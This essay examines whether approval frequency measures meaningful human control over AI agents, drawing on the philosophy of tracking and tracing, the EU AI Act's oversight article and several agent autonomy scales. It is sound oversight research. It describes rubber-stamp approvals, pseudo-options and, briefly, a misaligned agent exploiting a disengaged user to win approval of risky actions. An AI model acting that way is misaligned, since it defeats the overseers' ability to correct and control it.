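# Does approval frequency measure meaningful human control over AI agents?

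## Approvals, agent autonomy and meaningful human control

Approval frequency is the share of an AI agent's actions that require human approval. Many scales of agent autonomy rank agents by that share, or by the points in a task at which a human must approve. The assumption behind these scales is that a human who approves more of an agent's actions has more control over it. Whether that is true depends on what control means and on what happens between the agent's request and the human's response.

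An AI agent is a system that takes actions to pursue a goal, whereas a chatbot only answers. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes such systems as planning procedures of several steps, breaking large goals into smaller ones, using tools and choosing actions in open-ended settings with little supervision. For example, a developer might use a coding agent to repair a web shop, and the agent might make 200 tool calls in a working day. A tool call is a structured request from the agent's language model that specifies a tool and its inputs, such as a request to open a file, run a test or delete a folder. The model cannot carry out the request itself, so the software around it checks the request against the developer's settings. If the settings allow the call, the software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then chooses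 its next step. Otherwise the software pauses and shows the developer a permission prompt, a message asking a human to allow or refuse one proposed action. *Guarded Commits* (2026), a paper on human approvals in AI workflows, reports that Claude Code, Cursor and ChatGPT Workspace all have permission systems that hold back tool calls in this way before they run. If all 200 calls needed approval, the developer would see a prompt about every two and a half minutes for eight hours.

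If looser settings produce prompts for 60 of the 200 calls and the developer allows 57 of them, the approval frequency is 30 per cent and the approval rate, the share of approval requests that the human grants, is 95 per cent. Neither figure measures time. Approval latency is the time from request to decision, and consists of waiting time, before anyone looks at the prompt, and review time, while someone is looking at it. A prompt that appears during lunch may have a latency of forty minutes but a review time of three seconds. These quantities can also change independently. A change of settings can halve the approval frequency without affecting the approval rate, and a tired developer can start approving every request, raising the approval rate to 100 per cent, without any change in how often the agent has to ask.

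### The weapons debate and the human in the loop

Control is harder to define than any of these. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which, once launched, select and engage targets without further human intervention. The non-governmental organisation Article 36 introduced it in a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapon systems (Liu and Xu, 2025, *Human-controllable AI*), and by 2014 it had become a central theme of the United Nations talks on such weapons. Three objections to these weapons motivated it. Critics doubted that near-future robots could make the distinctions that the laws of war require, such as between combatants and civilians. Some held that it is wrong to leave a machine in charge of a human life, however good the machine is. Others feared that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a war crime or fatal accident, which philosophers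 call a responsibility gap.

The principle of meaningful human control won wide support before anyone had worked out a theory of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to provide one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, because policy-makers and engineers who accepted the principle did not know which rules or designs followed from it. They first argued that a human "in the loop", meaning one who takes part somewhere in the decision process, may still lack control. That person may influence some parts of the causal chain but not others that matter more morally, or may have too little information or too few options to influence anything. Their example, taken from earlier work by Horowitz and Scharre, is an operator whose whole task is to push a button by reflex whenever a light goes on. Because every action requires the operator's push, a count of approvals would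 show complete human involvement. They added that even someone who makes a real causal difference may lack meaningful control if they don't have the psychological capacity to respond well under the circumstances, or don't understand what the system can really do.

A dispute in the weapons literature closely resembles the present one about permission prompts. Peter Asaro insisted that a human operator must take a "near-time decision" to initiate each individual attack, which amounts to an approval frequency of 100 per cent for attacks. Roorda answered that no operator need take part at the moment of attack if commanders had followed a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, when they decided to deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed with Roorda in principle that a person can control an outcome without being close to it in time or space. But they disagreed with him about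 the facts, because an official procedure that obliges a commander to assess a complicated weapon does not make the commander able to do so. They concluded that a highly autonomous system can in principle remain under meaningful human control. It follows that more autonomy does not necessarily mean less control. Anyone who treats few approvals as high autonomy, and high autonomy as low control, assumes the opposite without arguing for it.

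### Guidance control, tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took their idea of control from guidance control, a concept in the philosophy of free will that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza described in 1998. Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, who hold that people can be morally responsible even for actions that earlier events fully determine. On their view, responsibility depends on the process that leads to the action, which they call the mechanism. The mechanism must be moderately responsive to reasons, meaning that in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances the person would recognise a strong reason to do otherwise and act on it. Someone with agoraphobia who sees a stranger in trouble outside may recognise the reason to help but be unable to leave the house, so the mechanism does not respond to that reason. The mechanism must also be the person's own, which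 requires them to see that their decisions have effects in the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for those effects. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by a random method, such as tossing a coin, cannot afterwards blame the method for the result.

The Delft philosophers extended the notion of a mechanism from a single mind to a whole system of people, software and devices. Responsiveness to reasons then becomes the tracking condition, which requires the system's behaviour to vary with the relevant human reasons. They borrowed this idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a true belief counts as knowledge only if the person would hold it if it were true and would not hold it if it were false. In the Delft philosophers' example, a television viewer following a Wimbledon final sees Federer serving for the match against Nadal and switches off,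 believing he has won. Rain had stopped play, and the channel was showing the previous year's final. Federer later wins, so the viewer's belief is true and reasonable, but it is not knowledge, because the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. Image classifiers can fail in the same way. One classifier told wolves from huskies well on its photographs only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf.

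Ownership of the mechanism becomes the tracing condition. At least one human who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. The same person must meet all of these requirements. If programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, and commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon, nobody satisfies the condition. A person can also be responsible for an outcome because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be incapable of responsible choice at the moment of the crash but still be responsible for it because they decided to drink before driving.

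Neither condition guarantees good conduct. On this account, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack controls the weapon and is culpable because of that control.

The tracking condition doesn't specify which reasons a system should respond to, and people usually have several for the same act. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) ordered these reasons by how close they are to the action. For example, a car steers right because its driver wants to leave the motorway, get home, go to bed early and do well at work the next day. Proximal reasons are simple and close to the action. Distal reasons are the plans behind it and, further out, the values and social norms that constrain those plans. Only the relative distance of reasons matters, so a vehicle on Mars that obeys a steering command after about fourteen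 minutes is still responding to a proximal reason. A delay between a human's intention and a machine's movement therefore doesn't prove that control has lapsed.

Their main case was a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla on "autopilot" failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road. The car responded well to the driver's proximal intentions, since it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But he also intended to arrive safely, and the car could not serve that intention because its sensors missed the lorry and it could neither recognise that he was not going to step in nor stop by itself at the roadside. Baum and colleagues apply the point to AI agents. They imagine an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. Each reply might fulfil her wish to have that message answered, while the replies together breach a norm she cares about much more, such as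 the confidentiality of unpublished work. They argue that if she approved every reply, she would lose the efficiency for which she deployed the agent, and if she looked only at overall patterns, she would see problems too late. Their proposal relies on rules that the human sets before the agent starts.

### One click on "allow"

Suppose the coding agent's 143rd tool call of the day is a command to free disk space by deleting a folder of exported data. The developer clicks "allow" two seconds after the prompt appears, and the folder turns out to have held nothing of value.

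Under the tracking condition, whether the click was control depends on whether the developer would have refused if the folder had contained the only copy of last month's orders. A developer who would have clicked anyway was right about the folder by luck, like the television viewer. Nozick's two conditionals correspond roughly to two measurable rates. Of the proposals shown to a human, the detection rate is the share of harmful or wrong ones that the human refuses, and the false refusal rate is the share of acceptable ones that the human refuses. Good tracking needs a high detection rate together with a low false refusal rate, since someone who allows everything scores zero on both and someone who refuses everything scores 100 per cent on both. The approval rate does not measure either of them. If 3 of the day's 60 prompts are harmful, a developer who refuses exactly those 3 has an approval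 rate of 95 per cent and a detection rate of 100 per cent. A developer who instead refuses 3 harmless proposals and approves the rest has the same approval rate but a detection rate of zero. Because the other 140 calls never reached the developer, it is also necessary to measure the coverage of harmful actions, which is the share of an agent's harmful actions that reach a human before they take effect.

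The developer may have met or failed the tracing condition that morning, before the two seconds, depending on whether they learned what the agent could do and chose its settings carefully. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system. The pilot has a duty to check beforehand, in person or through others, that the aircraft will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency, and the designers have a duty not to make that check impossible or unduly hard. By the same reasoning, a bad deletion might trace back to the developer's settings, to an employer who gave no training, or to a vendor whose prompt hid what the command would do. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe a related problem with cars, where manufacturers know a system's limits and shift responsibility for them to drivers through terms and conditions. A permission prompt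 can shift responsibility to users in the same way if a vendor treats each click as the user's assumption of risk.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, list conditions that are easier to check against a single click. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and define an overseer as effective if and only if he or she has causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (sufficient knowledge of the situation), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. They regard the first three as jointly sufficient for moral responsibility, and so equate effectiveness with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. For a click on "allow" to count as control, then, the developer needs the power to change the outcome, knowledge, enough time to use both, and a purpose of their own.

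An overseer has the power to change the outcome only if "refuse" leads to a different result from "allow". Sterz and colleagues call a choice that only seems to matter a pseudo-option, and mention stop buttons that do not work and workplaces where nobody acts on the overseer's decisions. An unattractive option is still real, so a button that halts a whole production line gives its holder causal power even if pressing it would rarely be sensible. Pseudo-options also occur with AI agents, and *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) opens with scenarios in which the interface records a human's decision but the work goes ahead regardless. The lack of a real choice also affects overseers. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment involving a drone crash in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and perceived a weaker causal link between themselves and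 the crash than participants who had one. These perceptions do not settle who was responsible, but they suggest that an empty choice weakens the sense of responsibility on which tracing relies.

Sterz and colleagues require the human to know enough to recognise the risk and which action would avert it, but not to have perfect knowledge. The developer would have to know roughly what was in the folder, whether a backup existed and whether anything else in the shop depended on it. The text of the command may show none of this. Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that a human may lack the knowledge to judge when to intervene if the system does not give her enough information to assess its recommendation, and that if she lacks this knowledge, others cannot appropriately hold her responsible for intervening or for failing to.

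Sterz and colleagues' definition has no separate condition for time, but they treat time pressure as something that undermines the other conditions. A few seconds may be too short to understand a warning, and an option that is open for a split second may close before anyone can use it. A fast decision can still be real and self-controlled in their view, as when someone slams a stop button by reflex because a factory robot is about to injure a worker. The two-second click differs because the contents of a folder, unlike the danger to the worker, are not visible at a glance. The time an approval needs therefore depends on how long it takes to find the information that would change the decision, and on whether the human can still pay attention. As an example of lost attention, Sterz and colleagues describe a person who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal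 mind would wander.

An overseer with power, knowledge and time may still lack the purpose of preventing harm. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager with two duties that conflict: hiring the best candidates and guarding against unfairness in the hiring software. The developer has a similar conflict, because they want the shop repaired by evening but are also supposed to stop the agent. If they click only to make the prompt go away, they are not judging the proposal by any standard it could have failed.

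All of this is a matter of degree, and Sterz and colleagues accept that oversight that is effective enough in one setting may fall short in another. Two seconds of review may be ample for an action on a folder of temporary files but reckless for one on a customer database, yet each adds one to an approval count. An auditor can't always recover the difference afterwards. *Guarded Commits* observes that in many deployments approval takes place outside the workflow's own records. The log may then preserve the decision without the evidence that the human saw.

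### Disagreement about the concept

The theory of tracking and tracing is influential, but the meaning of meaningful human control is still disputed. Liu and Xu report that the concept has no universally accepted definition, that it is not part of existing international humanitarian law, and that the United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, list further complaints from the literature, including that the concept is ill-defined, ignores the context of operation and gives designers nothing concrete to work with. They respond with four properties that a system under such control should have. First, it should have an explicit domain of morally loaded situations within which it ought to operate. Second, the humans and the AI in it should have compatible representations of the situation. Third,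 its actions should be explicitly linked to the actions of humans who are aware of their responsibility. Fourth, a human's responsibility should be proportionate to their ability and authority to control the system. The fourth property applies directly to permission prompts, because an employer who blames a developer for a bad approval should first have given that developer the ability and authority to refuse.

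Veluwenkamp raises a difficulty within the theory, which is that "reasons" can mean two things. A motivating reason is what moves a person to act, roughly a belief together with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. The two differ when someone is mistaken. For example, a woman who takes an umbrella because she wrongly expects rain has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one. Other writers on tracking had mostly taken reasons to be intentions, plans and other states of mind. Veluwenkamp argues that they should be facts, because tracking derives from theories of responsibility that are about responding to reasons that actually obtain. Suppose the developer wants the folder deleted, believing that it holds temporary files, when it actually holds the orders. An agent that deletes it has tracked the developer's reasons if these are motivating reasons,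 but not if they are normative ones, even though it did exactly what the developer wanted. Anyone who measures control has to choose between these readings, even if only implicitly. The detection rate is closer to Veluwenkamp's reading because it counts proposals that are in fact harmful or wrong.

A working definition can use what these positions share. Human control over a system is meaningful when the system responds to the relevant human reasons and others can rightly hold a suitably placed human responsible for it.

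### What the law asks of overseers

European law has its own version of the demand. The AI Act of the European Union requires human oversight for the systems it classes as high-risk, and the text of the European Commission's *Article 14*, in the version of 27 July 2026, puts the duty chiefly on design. Providers must build such systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must be in proportion to the risks, the context of use and the system's level of autonomy. The people who do the overseeing must be in a position, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

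- to understand the system's capacities and limitations and to monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces;
- to interpret the output correctly;
- to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- to intervene, or to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

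Sterz and colleagues find most of their own conditions in this list. The powers to override and to halt require causal power and self-control, and the duties to understand and interpret require epistemic access. Fitting intentions have little direct equivalent, because the law regulates conduct more than motive. They also note that the items vary in precision, from a concrete stop button to a loosely defined understanding of limitations.

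Nowhere does the article say how often a human must approve what a system does. The nearest it comes to a number is a special rule for remote biometric identification, under which nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately verified it, and even there the two must have the necessary competence, training and authority. (The rule has exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the law considers it disproportionate.)

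Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that is high-risk under the product legislation in Annex I. Under the original timetable, every rule of the Act would have applied by 2 August 2027. The EU delayed the rules partly because the technical standards meant to give providers concrete ways to comply were late.

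Those standards will have to settle what counts as effective oversight and how to check it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) treats as an open problem how to determine whether oversight is effective, whether overseers recognise automation bias, and whether they understand a system's limits well enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal analysis, adds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of that bias. An overseer who understands automation bias may still have too many prompts to review each one carefully.

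In the terms psychologists use for measurement, a construct is the property to be measured, such as temperature, anxiety or, here, meaningful human control. An indicator is the observable quantity used to represent it, such as the height of a column of mercury, a questionnaire score or an agent's approval frequency. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the indicator as a measure of the construct for a stated use. The height of the mercury is a valid indicator of temperature because it changes with temperature and not with humidity alone. Validity also depends on the use. An approval frequency of 30 per cent may be a good guide to how often the coding agent will interrupt its developer, but a poor one for an employer or regulator who wants to know whether the developer would have saved the orders.

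## How autonomy scales turn human involvement into levels

An autonomy scale is an ordered set of levels that describe how far an agent acts without human involvement. An assessor assigns a level by applying a rule to facts about the agent, which might come from its settings, a log of its prompts or a test with a human user. These sources can conflict, so the level depends partly on which ones the assessor uses.

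Graded scales of autonomy predate language models. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how people and computers share control of undersea vehicles and their manipulators, and set out ten levels of automation. At level 1 the human does the whole job. At level 10 the computer decides whether to do the job, does it if so, and decides whether to tell the human. At level 5 the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves, while at level 6 it selects an action and tells the human in time to stop it. If the operator does nothing, the action goes ahead at level 6 but not at level 5. An approval count would include every action carried out at level 5 and none at level 6, even if the operator at level 6 watched closely and stopped each bad one.

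Later scales often keep this division. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, reproduces a four-level scale from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). At the second level, the system acts only if a human approves, and at the third, it acts unless a human steps in.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases its scale on the user's role. It defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without user involvement. Autonomy in this sense is a design choice, so a developer can use the same model and tools to build an agent at any of the five levels. Even a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. The paper distinguishes autonomy from agency, which depends on what an agent's tools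 let it do. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy.

The paper illustrates all five levels with a single request, from a user who wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

- **Operator (L1).** The user plans and does the research, and the agent helps on request or suggests search queries. It acts on its own suggestions only after the user approves them.
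- **Collaborator (L2).** User and agent divide the work between them. The user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any point.
- **Consultant (L3).** The agent plans and does most of the work, but asks the user for expertise and preferences, such as which literature to explore further. The user can request changes but may have no way to take over.
- **Approver (L4).** The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or wants sign-off on a consequential action.
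- **Observer (L5).** The user can read activity logs and press an emergency off switch, and has no other means of involvement.

More frequent approvals do not steadily lower an agent's level on this scale, because approvals occur near both ends of it. At L1, the controls Feng and colleagues require include invocation or approval before the agent acts. At L4, they include approval of consequential actions. The two levels differ mainly in who plans the work.

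The difference between a consultant and an approver is even harder to express as a count. Suppose the agent is about to write the final report. At L4, where the user is an approver, the agent has already chosen a casual document with bullet points and asks the user to confirm. If the user refuses, it offers other formats. At L3, where the user is a consultant, the agent may instead ask what the report needs to do. In both cases the agent stops once and the user answers once, but the approver's first answer is only yes or no, while the consultant's can include an idea the agent did not have. L3 therefore requires an interface for detailed feedback as well as simple approvals.

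In this framework, a user is any human or AI that makes the initial request, so one agent can be another's approver. An assessor who treats L4 as evidence of human approval has to check separately that the approver is a person.

Feng and colleagues anticipated the main objection to treating L4 as control. Their open questions for that level include how to keep users engaged enough to avoid "meaningless rubber stamping", and how to stop a misaligned agent, one whose objective conflicts with its user's, from exploiting a disengaged user to get risky actions approved. They also ask how an agent can reliably tell which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval.

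### Certificates and assisted evaluation

Feng and colleagues propose using their levels to issue autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the maximum level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. To obtain one, a developer would submit a working agent to an outside body, such as a government institute, a non-profit or a company, along with an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The outside body would run private tests before issuing the certificate. The developer would have to renew it if the agent's tools or environment changed, because either change could affect when the agent seeks approval.

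One example in their argument for certificates also counts against simple approval. Some companies' safety frameworks treat the ability to earn money autonomously as a warning sign. An L5 agent that earns money alone would meet that criterion, while an L4 agent that fails without its user would not. But if the L4 agent needs only one easy approval to succeed, Feng and colleagues say, the two pose similar risks.

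A certifying body would also need a way to find an agent's level. Benchmarks that record only whether an agent finishes its tasks do not reveal how it involves people, so Feng and colleagues suggest an "assisted evaluation", in which a user stands by to help:

1. The agent attempts the tasks without any user involvement. If its accuracy or completion rate reaches a chosen threshold, its level is L5.
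2. If it falls short, the user adds the basic activities of an approver, such as approvals and rejections, and the agent tries again.
3. The user adds more involvement in each further round, starting with a consultant's, until the agent reaches the threshold.
4. The assessor reads the user's log or diary of their involvement and matches it to one of the five roles.

If the threshold is 80 per cent of tasks, an agent that completes 55 per cent alone, 72 per cent with an approver and 84 per cent with a consultant would be at L3. Five rounds can be expensive, so an evaluator may start at the level they expect and move up or down.

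This procedure does not fit the definition of autonomy as a design choice very well. The level depends on the least help the agent needs to succeed, and a better model generally needs less help, so replacing the model could raise the level even if the developer left the agent's interaction with users unchanged. The result also depends on how the evaluator handles permission prompts in the first round. If they stay on and nobody answers them, the agent stalls and cannot reach L5. If the evaluator turns them off, the evaluator is testing a different design from the one users will get. In either case, the threshold applies to task success, so an approver who approves every proposal would contribute as much to the score as a careful one, provided that the tasks got done.

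### Reading autonomy from code

Assessors can score an agent's autonomy without running it. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored the orchestration code, the software that passes a model's outputs to tools, other agents and people. They rated each application built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, as lower, middle or higher in autonomy on five attributes. Two concern the agent's possible impact: the actions it can take and the environment it runs in. The other three concern oversight: how the code orchestrates the agents' interactions, how it keeps a human in the loop, and how well people can observe the system.

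The main evidence for the human-in-the-loop attribute is one AutoGen setting with three values. With "always", an agent seeks human input after every step, which counts as lower autonomy. With "terminate", it continues until it receives a command to stop, which counts as middle autonomy. An application whose agents use a mixture of settings also counts as middle. With "never", an agent does not wait for human input once it has started, which counts as higher autonomy. Even "always" does not guarantee a human response, because a developer can configure an automatic reply that lets the agent continue after a delay.

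Three researchers scored ten applications and then agreed on a rating for each. For human involvement, they rated two applications as lower in autonomy, one as middle and seven as higher. For actions, they rated two as middle and eight as higher. No application was limited to conversation.

To check whether the raters had applied the criteria consistently, Cihon and colleagues calculated Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several raters that corrects for chance. If *P* is the share of rater pairs that agree and *Pₑ* is the share that would agree by chance, then

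κ = (*P* − *Pₑ*) / (1 − *Pₑ*),

so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.64 over all attributes, which they call substantial. It was 0.67 for orchestration, 0.65 for human-in-the-loop, 0.60 for environment, 0.47 for observability and only 0.30 for actions. Actions were difficult because developers can add tools of their own or combine AutoGen with other frameworks, so its settings do not show everything an agent can do.

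Kappa is low for actions partly because the applications were so alike. When most applications belong in one category, raters often agree by chance, which lowers kappa. If the individual ratings were spread like the consensus ratings, chance agreement would have been about 54 per cent for human-in-the-loop and 68 per cent for actions. Raw agreement would have been roughly 84 and 78 per cent, a much smaller gap than that between the kappas of 0.65 and 0.30. All of these figures are rough because there were only ten applications.

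Even when raters largely agree on individual settings, combining several settings into one level can be difficult. In two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, one sub-agent required a human while the sub-agents doing the work ran without one. The mixed-settings rule would put both at the middle level, but the consensus put GraphRAG at lower autonomy and Dream Team at higher autonomy. One possible reason is that a human may supply the main input in one application and serve only as a fallback in another, which a rater can't tell from the setting alone. Cihon and colleagues accept that a human in the loop may coexist with complex and possibly opaque activity among sub-agents. They add that a better assessment would consider the needs and competence of the intended users, which the code does not contain.

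### Independence and permission

Other scales describe the agent's independence more broadly. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels of driving automation. Its levels run from A.0, where the system can act only as dictated by its principal (the person or group it acts for), to A.5, where it performs all tasks without oversight. At A.2 the principal must stay engaged and be ready to take control at any time. At A.3 the system does most tasks independently but relies on the principal's input for critical decisions, and at A.4 it does everything alone under certain circumstances.

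They also assume that higher autonomy requires reducing the "frequency and strength" of external direction or oversight. Approval frequency measures at most the frequency, not the strength. A principal who gives one well-informed instruction a day may direct an agent more strongly than one who answers sixty prompts without reading them.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score an agent's efficacy separately, from E.0 to E.5, according to how much it can change its environment and how consequential that environment is. An agent with limited powers in the physical world gets E.3, the same as one with nearly full control of a simulation. A separate score is useful in finance, for example, where software that recommends trades and software that executes trades worth millions differ greatly in how much harm a mistake can do, however often each consults a human.

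In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at ExxonMobil define autonomy levels by what an agent is permitted to do. They compare agents to employees, who may be able to do a task alone but still need approval. They first rate an agent's capability from C1 to C5. This rating caps the autonomy level, from A1 to A5, that they then assign according to risk, reversibility and accountability. At A1, humans do the work and call on the agent for single tasks. At A2, the agent only advises. At A3, it acts under supervision. At A4, it pursues goals within fixed limits without approval of individual steps. At A5, it runs operations under policies that humans set beforehand.

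At A3, an action must have human approval, be reversible to a previous step, or come with a mechanism that limits the damage. One A3 agent can therefore have an approval frequency of zero and another 100 per cent. Zheng and colleagues stress that reversibility depends on the application. A coding agent's changes to a source-control repository can count as reversible because the repository keeps earlier versions, but commands that an agent sends to an industrial chemical process cannot.

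A single autonomy level may be too coarse to describe a whole agent. *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a review from April 2026, treats autonomy as a setting of the software around the model, which operators can adjust for each task, tool or organisational policy. The same agent might then read files freely, ask before sending an email, and have no access to the payment system.

### The 200-call agent on three scales

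An assessment can treat approvals as requirements in the design, requests at run time, or decisions that someone actually made. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, explain why requirements and requests can differ. A checkpoint is a pause that always occurs at a fixed step, whatever the quality of the agent's output. An escalation occurs when the agent pauses because it judges that it cannot or should not go on alone. An assessor can find checkpoints by inspecting the code, but the number of escalations depends on how often the agent recognises its own limits, so an overconfident agent will make fewer requests.

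Most autonomy scales define their levels by what they require. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), for example, an A2 agent may take a consequential action only after human approval or an equivalent outside confirmation. The human intervention rate, which Lassiter and Bent take from a 2026 paper by Xu, is instead based on what people actually do. It measures how often a supervisor has to step in with a manual approval, a rollback or another correction. One version divides the number of interventions by the number of steps.

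| Scale or measure | What the assessor looks at | Which approvals count | Where required approval falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Division of work between human and computer | Required by design | Level 5 of 10, with veto at level 6 |
| Feng and colleagues, user roles | The role the developer designed for the user | Required by design | L1, and L4 for consequential actions |
| Feng and colleagues, assisted evaluation | The user's log during test tasks | Requested and given at run time | L4, the first round with a user |
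| Cihon and colleagues | Settings in the orchestration code | Required by design | "Lower" if the agent consults a human after every step |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Tasks the system can do without its principal | Required by design, in general terms | Closest to A.3 |
| Zheng and colleagues | What the organisation authorises | Required by design | A3, as one of three options |
| *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* | The independence an agent may exercise | Required by design | A2 on a scale from A0 to A4 |
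| Human intervention rate, in Lassiter and Bent | A record of supervisors' interventions | Given at run time | No levels |

In the earlier example, the coding agent that repairs a web shop makes 200 tool calls and issues 60 prompts. If every answered prompt counts as an intervention, its human intervention rate equals its approval frequency of 30 per cent.

The agent is probably at L4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, because the developer supplied a goal, the agent made the plan, and the prompts concern actions specified in the settings. If the agent also asked which of two checkout designs would suit the shop's customers, and built its plan on the answer, the developer would be acting as a consultant and L3 would fit better, even though interruptions would rise only from 60 to 61.

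Under the code-based scheme of Cihon and colleagues, the agent's closest match for human involvement is "middle", because the software consults a human about only some steps. The agent is "higher" on actions because it can run arbitrary commands, and "higher" on environment if it runs directly on the developer's machine with internet access.

The agent's level on Zheng and colleagues' scale depends on the 140 calls that nobody saw. If those calls only read files, run tests and edit code under version control, the agent is at A3. If one of them sends an email to every customer and no safeguard limits the damage, the agent exceeds A3 despite its 60 prompts.

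If the developer tightens the settings so that all 200 calls need approval, the code-based rating falls from middle to lower. The A3 rating stays the same, or becomes correct if it was wrong before. The agent becomes hard to place on the user-role scale, because a user who approves every action fits the operator role, but an operator would also do the planning, which the agent still does. More than tripling the approval frequency therefore clearly moves the agent on only one of the three scales.

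### What counts as one action

An approval frequency needs a denominator, and the choice of denominator can change the result as much as any change in oversight. Cihon and colleagues raise this problem when they ask which is more autonomous, an agent that needs approval only after trying several tools for finding information or one that needs approval after every mouse click. They suggest that the answer might depend on the kinds of action that need approval.

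Suppose an agent buys a spare part through a supplier's website in 40 clicks, the last of which places the order. If the agent asks for approval before every click, its approval frequency is 100 per cent. If it asks only before the last click, its approval frequency is 2.5 per cent. In both cases, the human decides whether to buy the part. If the supplier offers a tool that places the order in a single call, an agent that asks before using it also has an approval frequency of 100 per cent, but the human receives one prompt instead of 40.

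The coding agent's 30 per cent is just as easy to change. Its vendor could bundle the 140 unprompted calls into 20 scripts of seven calls each. The developer would still see 60 prompts, but the total would fall to 80 calls, so the share would rise to 75 per cent. The vendor could instead keep the 140 calls separate and combine the 60 that need approval into ten scripts of six commands each. The developer would then approve 10 calls out of 150, or about 7 per cent. All these figures are counted correctly, and the same commands need a human's permission in each case.

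One remedy is to count only consequential actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes this approach, arguing that humans cannot approve every action as agents carry out longer and more complex sequences. It recommends human decisions at defined points that reflect an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and allows developers to relax approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable. Under this approach, the spare-part order contains one consequential action, and both versions of the agent submit it for approval.

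But someone then has to decide what is consequential. Safin and Balta offer a partial answer with a separate five-level scale of agency. At level 4, an agent creates a pending case note that a caseworker can still amend, and at level 5 it submits a completed filing that only a formal cancellation or appeal can undo. They insist that reversibility depends on the action and not on who authorised it, so a human's approval does not make a filing easier to undo. The scale helps when the type of tool makes an action's consequences plain, but it is less useful for a sequence of small edits that are each reversible and together break the shop's checkout during a sale.

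### The case for approval-based scales

Despite these problems, approval requirements have practical advantages over most other evidence of control. An assessor can find them before anyone uses the agent. Cihon and colleagues emphasise that inspecting code costs less than running an agent through tests and avoids the risk that the agent does damage during the assessment. Assessors could also apply the same inspection to large numbers of open-source agents or to successive versions of one agent. Measuring how well humans catch bad proposals would require people to spend time reviewing proposals.

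Developers can also change requirements. In the AutoGen study, most applications kept the framework's default settings for human oversight, although one, Composio, consistently overrode the default that confines code execution to a protected environment. Careful defaults in a framework could therefore influence many products that its makers never see, and an inspector could check whether those products had kept them.

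Levels give people from different professions a common vocabulary. Zheng and colleagues chose five because they wanted few enough for lawyers and risk managers to use, with criteria clear enough for different reviewers to reach the same conclusion. Safin and Balta adapted Feng and colleagues' levels for public administration, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses them to sort companies' internally built agents by risk, with stricter governance at higher levels. However, levels are comparable only within the same scale. The OECD places required approval at the second of four levels, while Feng and colleagues place approval of consequential actions at the fourth of five, so "level 2" or "level 4" means little unless the scale is named.

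People who work with agents also want the right to approve. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, surveyed professional developers at Microsoft about where they did and did not want AI in their work. They invited 8,000 developers, received 1,193 responses, and kept 448 after removing incomplete, careless and uninformative ones. The developers answered in their own words, and three language models from different companies sorted the resulting 1,535 statements about particular tasks onto a five-level scale by majority vote. Two researchers re-coded a sample and agreed closely with the result.

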